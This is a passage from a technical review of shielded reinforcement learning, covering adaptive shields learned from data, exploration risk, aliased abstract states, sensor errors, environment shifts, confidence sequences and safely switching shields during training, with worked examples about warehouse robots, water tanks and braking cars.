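Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues study this problem with an adaptive shield that starts with a known transition graph and unknown probabilities. They assume there is no simulator, so every violation during training happens in the real environment. They want a final policy that is safe and earns a high reward, and few violations while the agent learns it. The last aim conflicts with the other two because the agent may have to take an apparently risky action to find out that it is safe.

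Their algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start, and again after every u episodes, it estimates the transition probabilities from the counts and computes a new shield.
2. At each step, with probability 1 − ε, the agent takes the permitted action with the highest estimated return.
3. With probability ε, it picks at random from all actions, including those that the shield blocks.
4. After each step, it adds the observed transition to the counts and updates its estimate of the return.

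In the standard setting, ε is 0.05 and u is 1,000. The shield uses linearly updated intervals and looks 100 steps ahead. It permits an action if the worst-case risk is at most 5 per cent. If no action in a state meets this limit, the shield permits those whose risk is close to the lowest available, with a tolerance of 0.01.

With no data, the worst-case risk is close to 1 for almost every action that might eventually lead to an accident. Their risks then differ by less than the tolerance, so the fallback permits nearly all of them. A very pessimistic shield can therefore restrict the agent less before its first update than after it. In the experiments, the shield relied mainly on the fallback for the first 1,000 episodes. In three of the five environments, the agent's reward then dropped for a while after the first update because the permitted actions had changed so much.

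### Five environments, 100 repetitions

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations, with 100 repetitions of each run, in these environments:

- **Aircraft:** a plane avoids another that changes altitude at random.
- **Antlion:** an ant has to get round a predator and slips towards it more often the closer it gets.
- **Sinkholes:** the agent chooses among goals of different value and may slip into holes.
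- **Crossroads:** the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One is safe, and the other pays more but carries a risk.
- **Gravity:** the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, which may pull it in. Later checkpoints are riskier, and it can leave early.

The experiments compared the adaptive shield with no shield and with a shield that used the true probabilities. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the shield with the true probabilities. Agents without a shield were generally less safe, even though they received a penalty for each violation. In the gravity environment, their final policies crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes.

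The missing knowledge lowered the agent's reward but had little effect on safety. In gravity, the agent earned an average reward of 19.86 with the fully informed shield, and 4.5 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, 4 per cent were unsafe, but the average reward was only 8.27.

To measure the effect of step 3, Brorholt and colleagues also ran a version in which the shield restricted random actions. Once this shield had found one acceptable route, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new. This did little harm in some environments, where the first route was good enough, but in antlion and gravity the agent stopped exploring before it found better routes.

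Even with random actions from outside the shield, the agents in antlion explored little. In a sample run of 10,000 episodes, the two worst-case shields kept the ant to a few narrow paths, while the fully informed shield let it roam around its route. With a shield using smoothed point estimates, the ant explored even less and almost never left the area around the start. Smoothing gives each outcome of an untried action the same probability, so every untried action near the predator appears to carry considerable risk.

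Shields that assume the worst case did not always produce the safest policy. In the aircraft case, the standard shield's final policies were unsafe in about 8 per cent of episodes, above the 5 per cent limit. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and collects many samples from it, which make it look safer than less familiar routes.

Suppose, for example, that one route has caused 80 accidents in 1,000 trips and another has caused none in 10. At 95 per cent confidence, the risk is at most about 10 per cent on the first route and at most 26 per cent on the second. Both upper bounds exceed the 5 per cent limit, so the fallback picks the first route, although the second may be perfectly safe. More trips along the first route then widen the gap between the two bounds. An optimistic shield, which assumes the lowest risk in each interval, would let the agent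 try the second route. This greater freedom was an advantage in aircraft.

In crossroads, the final result with a shield horizon of 6 to 75 steps was the same as without a shield. The agent took the higher-reward road, earned a reward of 9.57 and had an accident in 40.1 per cent of episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, earned 5.12 and had no accidents.

If the risk on the higher-reward road were the same at every step, a total of 40.1 per cent would mean about 0.5 per cent per step. The risk over a 25-step horizon would then be 12 per cent, and the shield would have blocked the road. Most of the danger is therefore probably near the end. By the time the agent is within 75 steps of it, the agent has already chosen its road.

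In gravity, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps gradually reduced the final risk from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent and the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24. The horizon hardly mattered in antlion and sinkholes. In aircraft, episodes end after 20 steps, so extending the horizon beyond that has no effect.

**Update interval.** The next table gives the average reward of the final policy and its share of unsafe episodes for different values of u.

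| Environment | u = 250 | u = 500 | u = 1,000 | u = 1,500 | u = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.81 / 7.8% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.17 / 3.7% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 54.40 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% |
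| Gravity | −2.32 / 0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 11.02 / 3.5% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

No update interval is best in every environment. In antlion, updating every 250 or 500 episodes led to policies that were less safe and far less rewarding. This may be because an early first update ends the permissive phase before the ant has found the goal. In gravity, longer intervals raised the reward, but an interval of 2,000 episodes also doubled the risk. In sinkholes, the two shortest intervals gave the highest rewards. Tuning the interval u for a new environment would take several training runs, and the agent would have accidents in each.

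### The price of leaving the shield

Brorholt and colleagues point out that their shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one it has too little data on. Random exploration has the same weakness. At the turning to the wet aisle, a robot with two choices and ε = 0.05 takes the blocked route on 2.5 per cent of trips. If the aisle is harmless, the robot collects its 59 crossings in about 2,400 trips and probably slides once or not at all. If the true risk is 30 per cent, the robot still crosses it about 250 times in 10,000 trips and slides about 75 times. Yet two slides in the first seven crossings would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the risk exceeds the limit.

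An algorithm could instead explore a blocked action only until the data show whether it is safe. Brorholt and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, in which random choices favour rarely visited states and actions. They also suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter.

The risk from random steps grows with the length of the episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and one of the four actions in each state is dangerous. The agent then has a 1.25 per cent chance of randomly picking the dangerous action at each step, and does so at least once in 72 per cent of episodes. The shield's 5 per cent limit does not cover these steps, so it gives no guarantee for training as a whole.

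The agent also learns little about more distant states from isolated random steps. If the shield sends the agent back whenever it steps into unfamiliar territory, the agent needs three random choices in a row to get three steps in. With the same numbers, that happens about once in 512,000 attempts.

An agent that explores outside the shield loses the guarantee during training, but one that stays inside may never collect the data needed to loosen it. A shield can reduce this conflict by limiting how often the agent takes an action, as the budget-based shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does. Suppose the violation budget for each trip is 5 per cent. The long route has no risk, so the robot may enter the short aisle on one trip in twenty. Even if every crossing ended in a slide, the probability of a violation on any trip would be 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which meets the budget. The robot would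 have its 59 crossings after about 1,200 trips without breaking the guarantee.

This only works if the designer tolerates a fairly high risk. With a risk budget of one in a million, collecting the same data would take 59 million trips. The learner also needs an incentive to use that budget on an unfamiliar aisle, such as a bonus for visiting rarely tried states.

### Getting the missing data elsewhere

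**Simulators.** In a simulator, the robot can cross the wet patch 59 or 59,000 times without hurting anyone, but the resulting confidence level applies only to the simulated floor. If the real floor is more slippery, the shield opens the aisle based on a bound that may not hold there. A more cautious designer could use the simulator only to choose which blocked actions are worth testing in reality. The short aisle would be worth testing because it saves 20 steps per trip, while many other blocked actions could be left untested.

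Galesloot and colleagues use data sets collected by a baseline policy that ran without their shield, so the data can include actions that the shield would have blocked. But if the warehouse's earlier robot always avoided the wet patch, its records also lack data about crossing it. The method then copies the baseline and takes the long route too. Galesloot and colleagues note that guaranteeing an improvement over the baseline usually requires a prohibitive number of records for each action.

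A permitted action can provide information about a blocked one if the two share parameters in the model. In the train example of Feng and colleagues, the same two unknown constants affect every acceleration, so a gentle manoeuvre far from the stopping point also narrows the bounds for emergency braking. The warehouse designer could similarly assume that all wet floors are equally slippery and let the robot practise on one next to an empty wall. Like merging two states, this pools the data from two places. If the aisle has an oily floor, the pooled estimate understates the danger there.

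**A cautious backup policy.** Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let an agent move into unfamiliar territory as long as a cautious policy can still take over. This policy can come from a simulator or old data, but it must be safe under every model that seems plausible at the start. The method limits the expected total cost of an episode to a budget d. Costs at step t count for γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Before each step, the algorithm checks whether

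C + γ^t · Q(s, a) < d.

C is the discounted cost so far. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a in state s and then following the cautious policy, with a penalty added wherever the learned model is uncertain. If C + γ^t Q(s, a) is below d, the agent takes its own action; otherwise the cautious policy acts. For example, with d = 1, C = 0.3 and γ^t = 0.8, the agent may take an action with an estimated cost of 0.6 but not one with an estimated cost of 0.9.

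The agent plans its exploration inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still have collected. It also receives a bonus for reaching states where the model is uncertain, so it learns to approach those states without triggering the takeover. Each visit in the real environment makes the model more accurate nearby, which reduces the safety margin added for uncertainty and lets the agent go a little further next time.

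Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode and eventually finds a nearly optimal safe policy. The proof assumes normally distributed noise and smooth dynamics with known bounds on their complexity. They also tested the method on real hardware. However, the method's surcharge for model uncertainty can be very large. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the formula multiplies the uncertainty by 2,970. An uncertainty of 0.001 at the next step then adds about 3 to the forecast, which is three times the budget in the example.

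Discounting also weakens the guarantee for late accidents. At γ = 0.99, an accident at step 200 counts only 13 per cent as much as one at the start.

This gradual expansion suits continuous systems, where data from one state gives information about nearby states. It won't let the robot into the wet aisle if the model treats the probability of sliding there as a separate unknown, because nothing the robot learns on the dry floor narrows the interval for that probability. Once the robot slides, no backup policy can help.

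The warehouse staff could also arrange the 59 crossings themselves as supervised trials. Their best option is to clear the forklift lane first. The robot then slides as often as it normally would, the log records each slide, and nobody gets hurt. Having the robot drive slowly is also safer, but it may slide more often at full speed, so the result applies only to slow driving.

When a supervisor stops a crossing, there is no way to know whether it would have ended in a slide. If the supervisor tends to step in just before a slide, leaving out the stopped crossings makes the aisle look safer than it is. Counting them as slides avoids this error, but then a single stop raises the required number of crossings from 59 to 93.

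Some systems have no emergency stop. Wendl and colleagues criticise one earlier method for relying on a stop that can in effect freeze time in any state, and mention another that needs a manual reset after every step. Such methods could work for a warehouse robot, which can stop and wait for someone to carry it back, but not for an aircraft on a collision course.

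## How a refined shield becomes unsafe without warning

A shield's designer can tell that it blocks too much from the low reward and the many overruled actions, but may see no sign that it blocks too little. At each step the shield looks up the current cell in its table and returns the permitted actions, whether or not the model behind the table fits the environment. Running the solver again yields the same table, because the table is correct for that model.

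Accidents don't quickly show that a shield is unsafe either, because a shield that tolerates some risk also allows some accidents. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and a permitted action has a true risk of 10 per cent. To conclude at 95 per cent confidence that the risk exceeds the limit, the designer needs to see at least six accidents in the first 50 attempts, and the chance of seeing that many is only 38 per cent.

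With too little data, refinement can make a shield unsafe without warning by deleting a transition that can occur, relying on a point estimate that happens to understate the risk, or merging states that should stay separate. Other errors persist however much data the agent collects, and some get worse as it collects more.

### One average for ten levels

Suppose the tank's designer now tolerates a 5 per cent risk of overflow per opening and has the log of an earlier controller that ran without a shield. In this version of the tank, the valve delivers 2 litres half the time and, independently, nothing flows out half the time. The log contains 10,000 openings in the undivided cell 90–99. The controller made 98 per cent of them at 90 to 97 litres, where a single opening cannot fill the tank, and the other 2 per cent at 98 litres, where an opening fills it with probability 25 per cent. It never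 opened the valve at 99 litres, where the risk would be 75 per cent.

The average risk in the cell is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5 per cent, so the log contains about 50 overflows. Hoeffding's margin at 95 per cent confidence is 1.4 percentage points, so the upper bound is 1.9 per cent. The new shield therefore permits opening throughout the cell, including at 98 and 99 litres.

The agent then learns that the heater costs least when the tank is nearly full. It keeps the level high, and 40 per cent of its valve openings now happen at 98 litres. The risk per opening rises to 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 per cent, and after seven openings the tank is more likely than not to have overflowed. The valve and the outflow work as before. Only the policy has changed, partly because the shield allowed the agent to open the valve near the top.

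This error, called aliasing, occurs when one cell groups concrete states that differ in danger. More data from the old controller makes the mistaken estimate look more certain. With a million openings in the log, the upper bound would be 0.64 per cent.

Old data also delay the correction. If the designer adds the new openings to the old counts, the upper bound stays below 5 per cent for about 5,600 more openings, and about 560 of those overflow the tank. With a million old openings, the bound would stay below 5 per cent for about 860,000 new ones.

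If the log records concrete states, sorting its entries by litre shows that all 50 overflows came from the 200 openings at 98 litres.

### The assumption that aliasing breaks

Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out what a learner estimates when it counts transitions between cells. For a cell C, an action a and a next cell C′, the estimate approaches

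Σ ω(s, a) · Pr(C′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the concrete states s in C. The weight ω(s, a) is the share of the logged attempts that started from s, so it depends on the policy that collected the data. In the tank, the weight of 98 litres rises from 0.02 to 0.40, and the probability of "full" rises with it.

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the next cell may depend on earlier history as well as on the current cell and action. Citing earlier work, it warns that in that case, changing the policy during learning can cause an algorithm with a proven limit on its mistakes to make arbitrarily many.

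The soundness theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues excludes such cells by definition. Two concrete states may share a cell only if they have the same safety labels and available actions, and each action has the same possible probabilities of leading to each next cell. The levels 97, 98 and 99 fail the last condition, since opening the valve fills the tank with probability 0, 25 and 75 per cent respectively. The cell therefore has no single true probability for the learned interval to contain. The interval may well contain the old controller's average, but the theorem does not cover averages. An interval that reached up to 75 per cent would cover every level and make the shield sound again, but the shield would then block opening the valve anywhere in the cell.

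Starre and colleagues also found that samples from a mixed cell may depend on each other, although Hoeffding's inequality assumes they are independent. In their example, cell A contains two concrete states. From the first, the process moves to cell B with probability 0.6 and otherwise to cell C. From the second, it moves to B with probability 0.4 and otherwise to C. After B it returns to the first state, and after C to the second. Starting from the first state, the chance that the first two moves out of A both lead to B is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the moves were independent, it would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 (the paper prints 0.321), where 0.52 is the overall chance that the second move leads to B. The tank behaves similarly, because an opening at 98 litres often leaves the level near 98, so risky openings come in clusters.

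They use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which allows for this kind of dependence. In the form they use, it doubles the tank's margin to 2.7 points. This raises the upper bound to 3.2 per cent, and the shield still permits opening the valve. The new bound is valid only for the average over the levels at which the old controller opened the valve.

To draw conclusions about individual states from the average, Starre and colleagues assume that any two states in a cell differ by at most η in their probability of reaching any other cell. They use this assumption to bound the loss of reward, but it would also help a shield, because no state's risk could exceed the average by more than η. If a designer can prove that η is 0.01, adding one percentage point to the bound is enough, but in the tank's top cell η is 0.75, so the designer would have to add 75 points.

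### When the environment changes

Even a perfectly drawn cell doesn't help if the environment no longer behaves as it did when the agent collected the data. Brorholt and colleagues explicitly make the usual assumption that their environment is static.

*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when this premise fails. A robot had to cross a frozen lake, a grid of ten by ten tiles with 16 holes. For the first 350 of 700 episodes, each action moved the robot one tile. Then the ice became slippery and each action moved it two tiles, until the lake returned to normal for the final episodes. The shield had the locations of the holes, used a small neural network to predict how far each action would move the robot, and checked one step ahead.

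The shielded robot did not fall into any holes during the first 350 episodes. After the change, the network still predicted moves of one tile. If the robot stood two tiles from a hole, the shield permitted a move toward it because the predicted move ended one tile short. The robot instead moved two tiles and fell in.

The Fear Field method adds a safety margin whenever a prediction is wrong. If the robot ends up one tile away from where the network predicted, the shield also keeps it off every tile within one tile of a hole. The network retrains on 1,000 recorded steps at a time, and the margin disappears once the network correctly predicts 800 steps in a row.

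Over 50 trials, the average rate of unsafe states was 0.77 per cent without a shield, 0.0156 per cent with the ordinary shield and 0.0018 per cent with Fear Field. The ordinary shield's failures came in the episodes right after the change, but these averages also include long periods in which nothing changed. With Fear Field, 60 per cent of the trials had no falls. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues attribute the remaining falls to inaccurate retraining. The margin can't prevent a fall on the first slippery step, because no prediction has failed yet.

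In 2 of the 50 trials, the agent never recovered after the ice returned to normal. The network had not updated properly, so the robot kept moving into a hole and collected no data that could have corrected the network.

The change in the lake was easy to detect because the lake was deterministic, so the first slippery step contradicted the prediction. In a random environment there may be no contradiction. If a new floor polish raises the risk of sliding in the wet aisle from 1 to 10 per cent, each slide is still possible under the model. Only the frequency of slides reveals the change, and there is a 12 per cent chance that the next 20 crossings contain none.

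*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) infers the changed dynamics during operation, but its bound on average cost depends on how well the learned model predicts.

### Accidents that the labels miss

A method can count only the accidents that its labels record. Suppose opening the valve in some state overflows the tank 10 per cent of the time, but the overflow sensor detects only 40 per cent of overflows. The risk estimated from the log is then 4 per cent. With Hoeffding's margin at 95 per cent confidence and a limit of 5 per cent, the shield blocks the opening until the log holds about 18,400 attempts. It then permits the opening permanently, so the extra data makes a safe shield unsafe.

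Each undetected overflow looks like an ordinary step in the log, so the log contains no evidence against the model. Only a second source of evidence, such as a wet floor, can reveal the error.

The shield also relies on sensors to identify the current state. Suppose a camera reads the water level correctly except at 98 litres, where it reads 97 half the time. If the level is 98 in 2 per cent of the images, the camera is right 99 per cent of the time. If a new policy raises that share to 40 per cent, the camera's accuracy falls to 80 per cent. Its overall accuracy is an average over the visited states, like the risk in the top cell.

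In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) distinguish the effect of a new policy from a change in the sensor itself. (A POMDP is an MDP whose state the agent cannot observe directly.) A new policy changes how often the agent visits each state but not the error rate in each state. A "deployment shift", such as a steamed-up lens, changes the error rates.

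The distinction matters for shields that use conformal prediction, which replaces a single reading with a set of possible readings that contains the truth with a chosen probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reports a case study in which such a shield made unsafe states less likely than a shield that assumed perfect perception did. But the usual guarantee for conformal sets requires new readings to be statistically interchangeable with the old ones, and Scarbro and Mangal point out that a change of policy can break this requirement.

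Scarbro and Mangal instead estimate the sensor's error rates separately for each state, with Clopper–Pearson intervals. They assume exact knowledge of how the system moves between states, and start from an ordinary shield for an agent that observes the true state. At run time, their shield keeps track of every belief that fits the readings so far, where a belief b assigns a probability b(s) to each state s. It permits action a if

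Σ b(s) · χ(s, a) ≥ β

for all these beliefs. Here χ(s, a) is 1 if the ordinary shield permits a in s and 0 otherwise, and β is a chosen threshold.

For example, suppose the tank is equally likely to be at 97 or 98 litres and the camera reads 97. If the chance of misreading 98 as 97 is between 40 and 60 per cent, according to the intervals, the probability that the level is 98 is between 29 and 37.5 per cent. The strict shield allows opening at 97 but not at 98, so in the worst case the opening is only 62.5 per cent likely to be acceptable. With β = 0.9, the new shield blocks it. A shield that treated the reading as exact would permit it, and the misreading would go unnoticed because both levels are plausible.

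This approach still works when the policy changes, but it covers a deployment shift only if the new error rates stay inside the intervals. It also needs training data that gives the correct state for each reading. The version with a soundness guarantee was too slow for the largest of the four test problems, and the faster version, which uses sampling, has no such guarantee.

### Why leaving the model counts as a win

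Sometimes the shield observes the environment doing something the model excludes, which shows that the model is wrong. In the tank game of Alshiekh and colleagues, such an observation moves the shield into the "paradise" state, where it blocks nothing.

A departure from the model has to count as a win for the agent because the environment player may choose any observation. If it counted as a loss, the environment could win from anywhere, for instance by raising the level from 50 to 100 litres in one step. The agent's winning region would then be empty, so there would be no shield.

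In the original paper, the tank's valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres, because three steps at 2 litres each would take the level from 94 to 100. If a pressure surge raises the level from 60 to 63, the model automaton enters its error state, and the game moves to the "paradise" state, which it never leaves. From then on, the table permits opening the valve at 99 litres.

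The correctness proof remains valid throughout and shows that the specification can fail only once the model has failed. An engineer can therefore connect the model's error state to an alarm and a cautious fallback. The alarm would come in time after the jump from 60 to 63, but after a jump from 97 to 100 it would come at the same time as the overflow.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) adds such an alarm. GR(1) is a form of temporal logic in which a specification sets out guarantees that must hold if its assumptions about the environment hold. One of the paper's examples is a pump in a mine, which must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because of the risk of explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do,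 no action meets both requirements, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

Their system includes an Environment Checker, which compares every step with the stated assumptions. When it finds a violation, the system pauses the agent, and a logic-based learner weakens the broken assumption. If no controller can meet the guarantees under the weaker assumption, the learner weakens a guarantee as well. In the pump example, it has to weaken either the guarantee against flooding or the one against explosions, and the mine's operators may not want an algorithm to make that choice.

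This kind of checker detects only behaviour that the assumptions exclude. It would not detect the error in the tank's mixed top cell, where the model includes every overflow but gives it too low a probability. It would also miss an overflow that the sensor failed to report.

### How often a rare rule escapes the sample

An alarm also comes too late if the first departure from the model is the accident. Aguilar Martín measured how often sampling misses such a danger. For the cart that can hit a wall, the acceptance test used 40 random runs and a simulator that was exact except that it had no wall. The farther away the wall was, the fewer runs reached it.

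| Position of the wall | Random runs that hit it | Chance that all 40 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | about 2 in 10 million |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the formula (1 − r)^N, which the experiment confirmed. With the wall at 8 and a separate estimate of r, the formula predicted that the faulty simulator would pass 66.2 per cent of tests, and it passed 66.7 per cent of the 300 tests run.

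The wall became harder to find by random sampling, but the planner that relied on this simulator still hit it in all 20 episodes at every position. Its average return never exceeded 0.94, compared with 17.77 for a planner that knew about the wall.

Making the test stricter did not help. Aguilar Martín varied the allowed difference between simulator and reality from one billionth to 0.3, and the test missed the wall equally often, because the simulator makes no error until the cart reaches the wall. The same test reliably rejected a simulator with twice the true drag, even though that error did not harm the planner's results. Testing on a second, independent set of 40 runs would help somewhat. With the wall at 8, the chance that both sets miss it is 40 per cent.

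These experiments involved simulators and planners, not shields, and the formula assumes independent random runs. An agent's log is different because earlier experience influences later runs. Aguilar Martín gives a general formula for this case. The chance of missing the danger in N runs is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_N),

where r_i is the chance that run i reveals the danger, given that no earlier run did. Suppose a shield or a cautious policy keeps the agent away from the wall, so that every r_i is zero. The product then stays at 1, and even an endless log is no evidence that the wall doesn't exist.

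Even when a sample includes the danger, a simulator written from it may miss the rule. When language models wrote the simulators, two models of the GPT-5.4 generation recovered the exact rule for a wall or a similar stop in 105 of 111 attempts in which the sample contained a collision. In another test system, the danger was a region of a plane where a moving object got stuck. None of 156 simulators captured the region's rule, although the samples showed objects getting stuck. In one version of this experiment, a three-line curve fit recovered the region from every sample, so those samples contained enough information to find it.

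At every step, the simulator predicted that the stuck cart would move, the cart stayed where it was, and the planner made the same plan again. These repeated errors were a clear sign of the problem, so Aguilar Martín tested a planner that marks where predictions have failed and rejects plans that cross those places. For the cart and a pendulum with a stop, a single collision was enough to mark the danger at all 11 settings tested. For a circular region, the method failed in 7 of 20 episodes at the farthest setting. Aguilar Martín attributes this to the method's tie-breaking rule, which uses an unsigned distance and so doesn't distinguish between the two sides of a boundary.

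## Testing and replacing the shield during training

A designer can catch some faulty updates by testing each new shield before it takes over. A careful update has six steps:

1. Freeze the data. The update works on a copy of the log because the live log keeps growing.
2. Revise the model. Observed transitions that the model lacks go in first, since adding them is always sound. Splits and removals follow.
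3. Compute the new shield while the agent continues under the old one.
4. Test the new shield on data that played no part in building it.
5. Switch when the agent is in a state that the new shield can keep safe.
6. Keep the old shield and its model in case the agent has to go back to them.

The third step can be slow. For Pranger and colleagues' traffic shields, the solver took 0.2 seconds with every queue capped at 10 cars and 15 seconds with a cap of 30. An earlier method, which treats the traffic light controller as an adversary, took over ten minutes with a cap of 9. Pranger and colleagues skip the fourth step and deploy every new shield immediately. That is reasonable when a bad shield only lengthens a queue, but riskier when it can cause an accident.

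### When the agent is outside the new winning region

If an update to the abstract model only removes transitions, the environment has fewer moves, so every winning state stays winning and the agent can switch to the new shield at any time. An update that adds transitions can leave the agent in a state that has no safe action under the new model.

Suppose a car's shield is based on a braking deceleration of 6 m/s², and new measurements show that the deceleration may be as low as 4 m/s². The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from an obstacle. It needs 33.3 metres to stop under the old model but 50 under the new one, so it is inside the old winning region and outside the new one.

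If the agent's current state is unsafe under a new shield, one option is to keep the old shield until the agent reaches a state that is safe under the new one. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) do this in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* for a robot that can detect obstacles only within a square around itself. Their shield treats everything outside the square as unsafe, so it keeps the robot within the area visible to it when the shield was computed. At every step, the algorithm computes a new shield for the current view and switches to it if the robot's position is safe under that shield. They prove that the robot stays safe and always has a permitted action, provided the obstacles do not move.

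To save time, Corsi and colleagues compute one shield in advance for each grid cell that might contain an obstacle. At run time, they keep only the actions that all the relevant shields permit. In some states the shields may have no permitted action in common, so the algorithm also removes these dead ends. In 70 random navigation problems, this computation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch. The simulated robot acted every tenth of a second, so a real robot would often have to keep using an old shield during the computation. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck.

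Waiting is safe for this robot because new obstacles do not make its old model false. The car's old shield, however, relies on the braking rate that is now in doubt. At 45 metres from the obstacle, it still lets the car hold its speed for another half second. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it then hits the obstacle at 11 m/s. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed to about 6 m/s.

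Designers can often avoid the problem by switching shields only between episodes, when the agent returns to a known safe starting state. Fulton and Platzer describe a similar rule for tasks made up of subtasks. When the agent finishes a subtask in a state where the next one can safely start, their algorithm restores all the candidate models it had discarded, because the next subtask may follow different equations.

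The agent can also hand control to a simple backup policy with its own safety proof. In Feng and colleagues' train example, this policy brakes with maximum force. However, the proof must cover the agent's current state under the new model, and no such proof exists for the car at 45 metres. Feng and colleagues avoid this situation by requiring that new knowledge never make a safe state unsafe.

If neither option is available, the agent can take the action with the lowest estimated risk, as it does under the shields of Pranger and Könighofer when no action meets the threshold. A shield without probabilities can't rank actions this way, because outside the winning region it classes every action as losing. For the car, the designer could instead rank actions by impact speed.

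| Response | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old shield for now | An old model that is still an over-approximation | Safety, but perhaps no switch |
| Verified backup policy | A proof that covers the current state under the new model | Safety while the backup acts |
| Least risky action | A risk estimate for each action | Nothing |

### Sharing the error allowance among updates

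Suppose a designer accepts, at each of 30 updates, a 5 per cent chance that the learned intervals miss the true probabilities. These chances add up to 150 per cent, so the sum puts no useful limit on the chance of at least one miss. If the errors were independent, that chance would be 79 per cent. Successive updates share much of their data, so the real figure is probably lower by an unknown amount.

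A designer who knows that there will be 30 updates can give each one a thirtieth of the allowance. If the number is unknown, update k can use

δ · 6/(π²k²).

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, so the total never exceeds δ, however many updates follow. The table uses δ = 5 per cent and the example of the robot's wet aisle, which opens once the upper bound on the risk of sliding falls below 5 per cent. With the whole allowance, the aisle opened after 59 crossings without a slide.

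| Update | Allowance | Crossings without a slide needed to open the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 69 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 96 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 158 |
| 30 | 0.0034% | 201 |
| 1,000 | 0.000003% | 338 |

The thousandth update needs only about five times as much data as the first, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of k.

Feng and colleagues' safety budget serves the same purpose, but it can run out. They allowed a total error of one in a thousand for training on a single fixed track, and one in ten million per episode when the environment changed between episodes. The per-episode allowance adds up to 0.04 per cent over 400,000 training steps in episodes of 100 steps.

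### When the agent chooses the sample size

These allowances are not enough if the sample size depends on the data. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) stresses that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines how often the agent tries an action, and it depends on earlier outcomes. For example, a robot that slides early may avoid the aisle afterwards and so collect fewer samples there than a robot that did not slide early.

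Suppose the true risk of sliding in the aisle is just above 5 per cent. The warehouse staff supervise test crossings, recompute the 95 per cent bound after each one and open the aisle as soon as the bound falls below 5 per cent. The bound does so after 59 crossings with no slides, 93 with one, 124 with two, 153 with three or 181 with four. Checking only once, after 59 crossings, would wrongly open the aisle with a probability of just under 5 per cent, but checking after every crossing up to the 181st raises that probability to about 12 per cent.

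A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that satisfies

Pr(every interval contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α.

Ordinary confidence intervals satisfy this only for each sample size separately. *Universal Inference* (2019) notes that a confidence sequence also remains valid at random times that depend on the data, including times chosen afterwards. It therefore remains valid when a learning policy determines the visit counts, provided the probability being estimated stays the same from visit to visit.

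A simple confidence sequence applies the formula for updates to sample sizes instead, giving sample size n an allowance of δ · 6/(π²n²). Hoeffding's margin then becomes

√( ln(π²n²/(3δ)) / (2n) ).

With δ = 0.001 and a limit of 5 per cent, the robot that slid in 2 per cent of its attempts to drive north would need about 15,200 attempts instead of 4,200 before the shield permitted the action. More refined confidence sequences are narrower.

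One sequence covers every update, so the designer no longer has to divide the allowance among updates. But splitting a cell creates new probabilities, which need their own allowance. For each probability, the shield can also keep only the values that lie in every interval so far. The range then never widens, so the calculated worst-case risk never rises and an update cannot leave the agent stranded. If no value remains, either the sequence has failed, which happens with probability at most δ, or an assumption is wrong, for example because the floor has changed.

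### Proposing and certifying a larger safe set

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) makes testing a new shield part of the update. The method uses one set of rollouts (runs of the agent in the environment) to propose a larger safe set and independent rollouts to certify it. It changes the shield only if the certification succeeds.

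Their safe sets resemble winning regions, but allow some risk and cover a limited horizon. From every state in the set, some policy must keep the agent inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They present their online algorithm for N = 1, where each state in the set needs an action that keeps the next state in the set with that probability.

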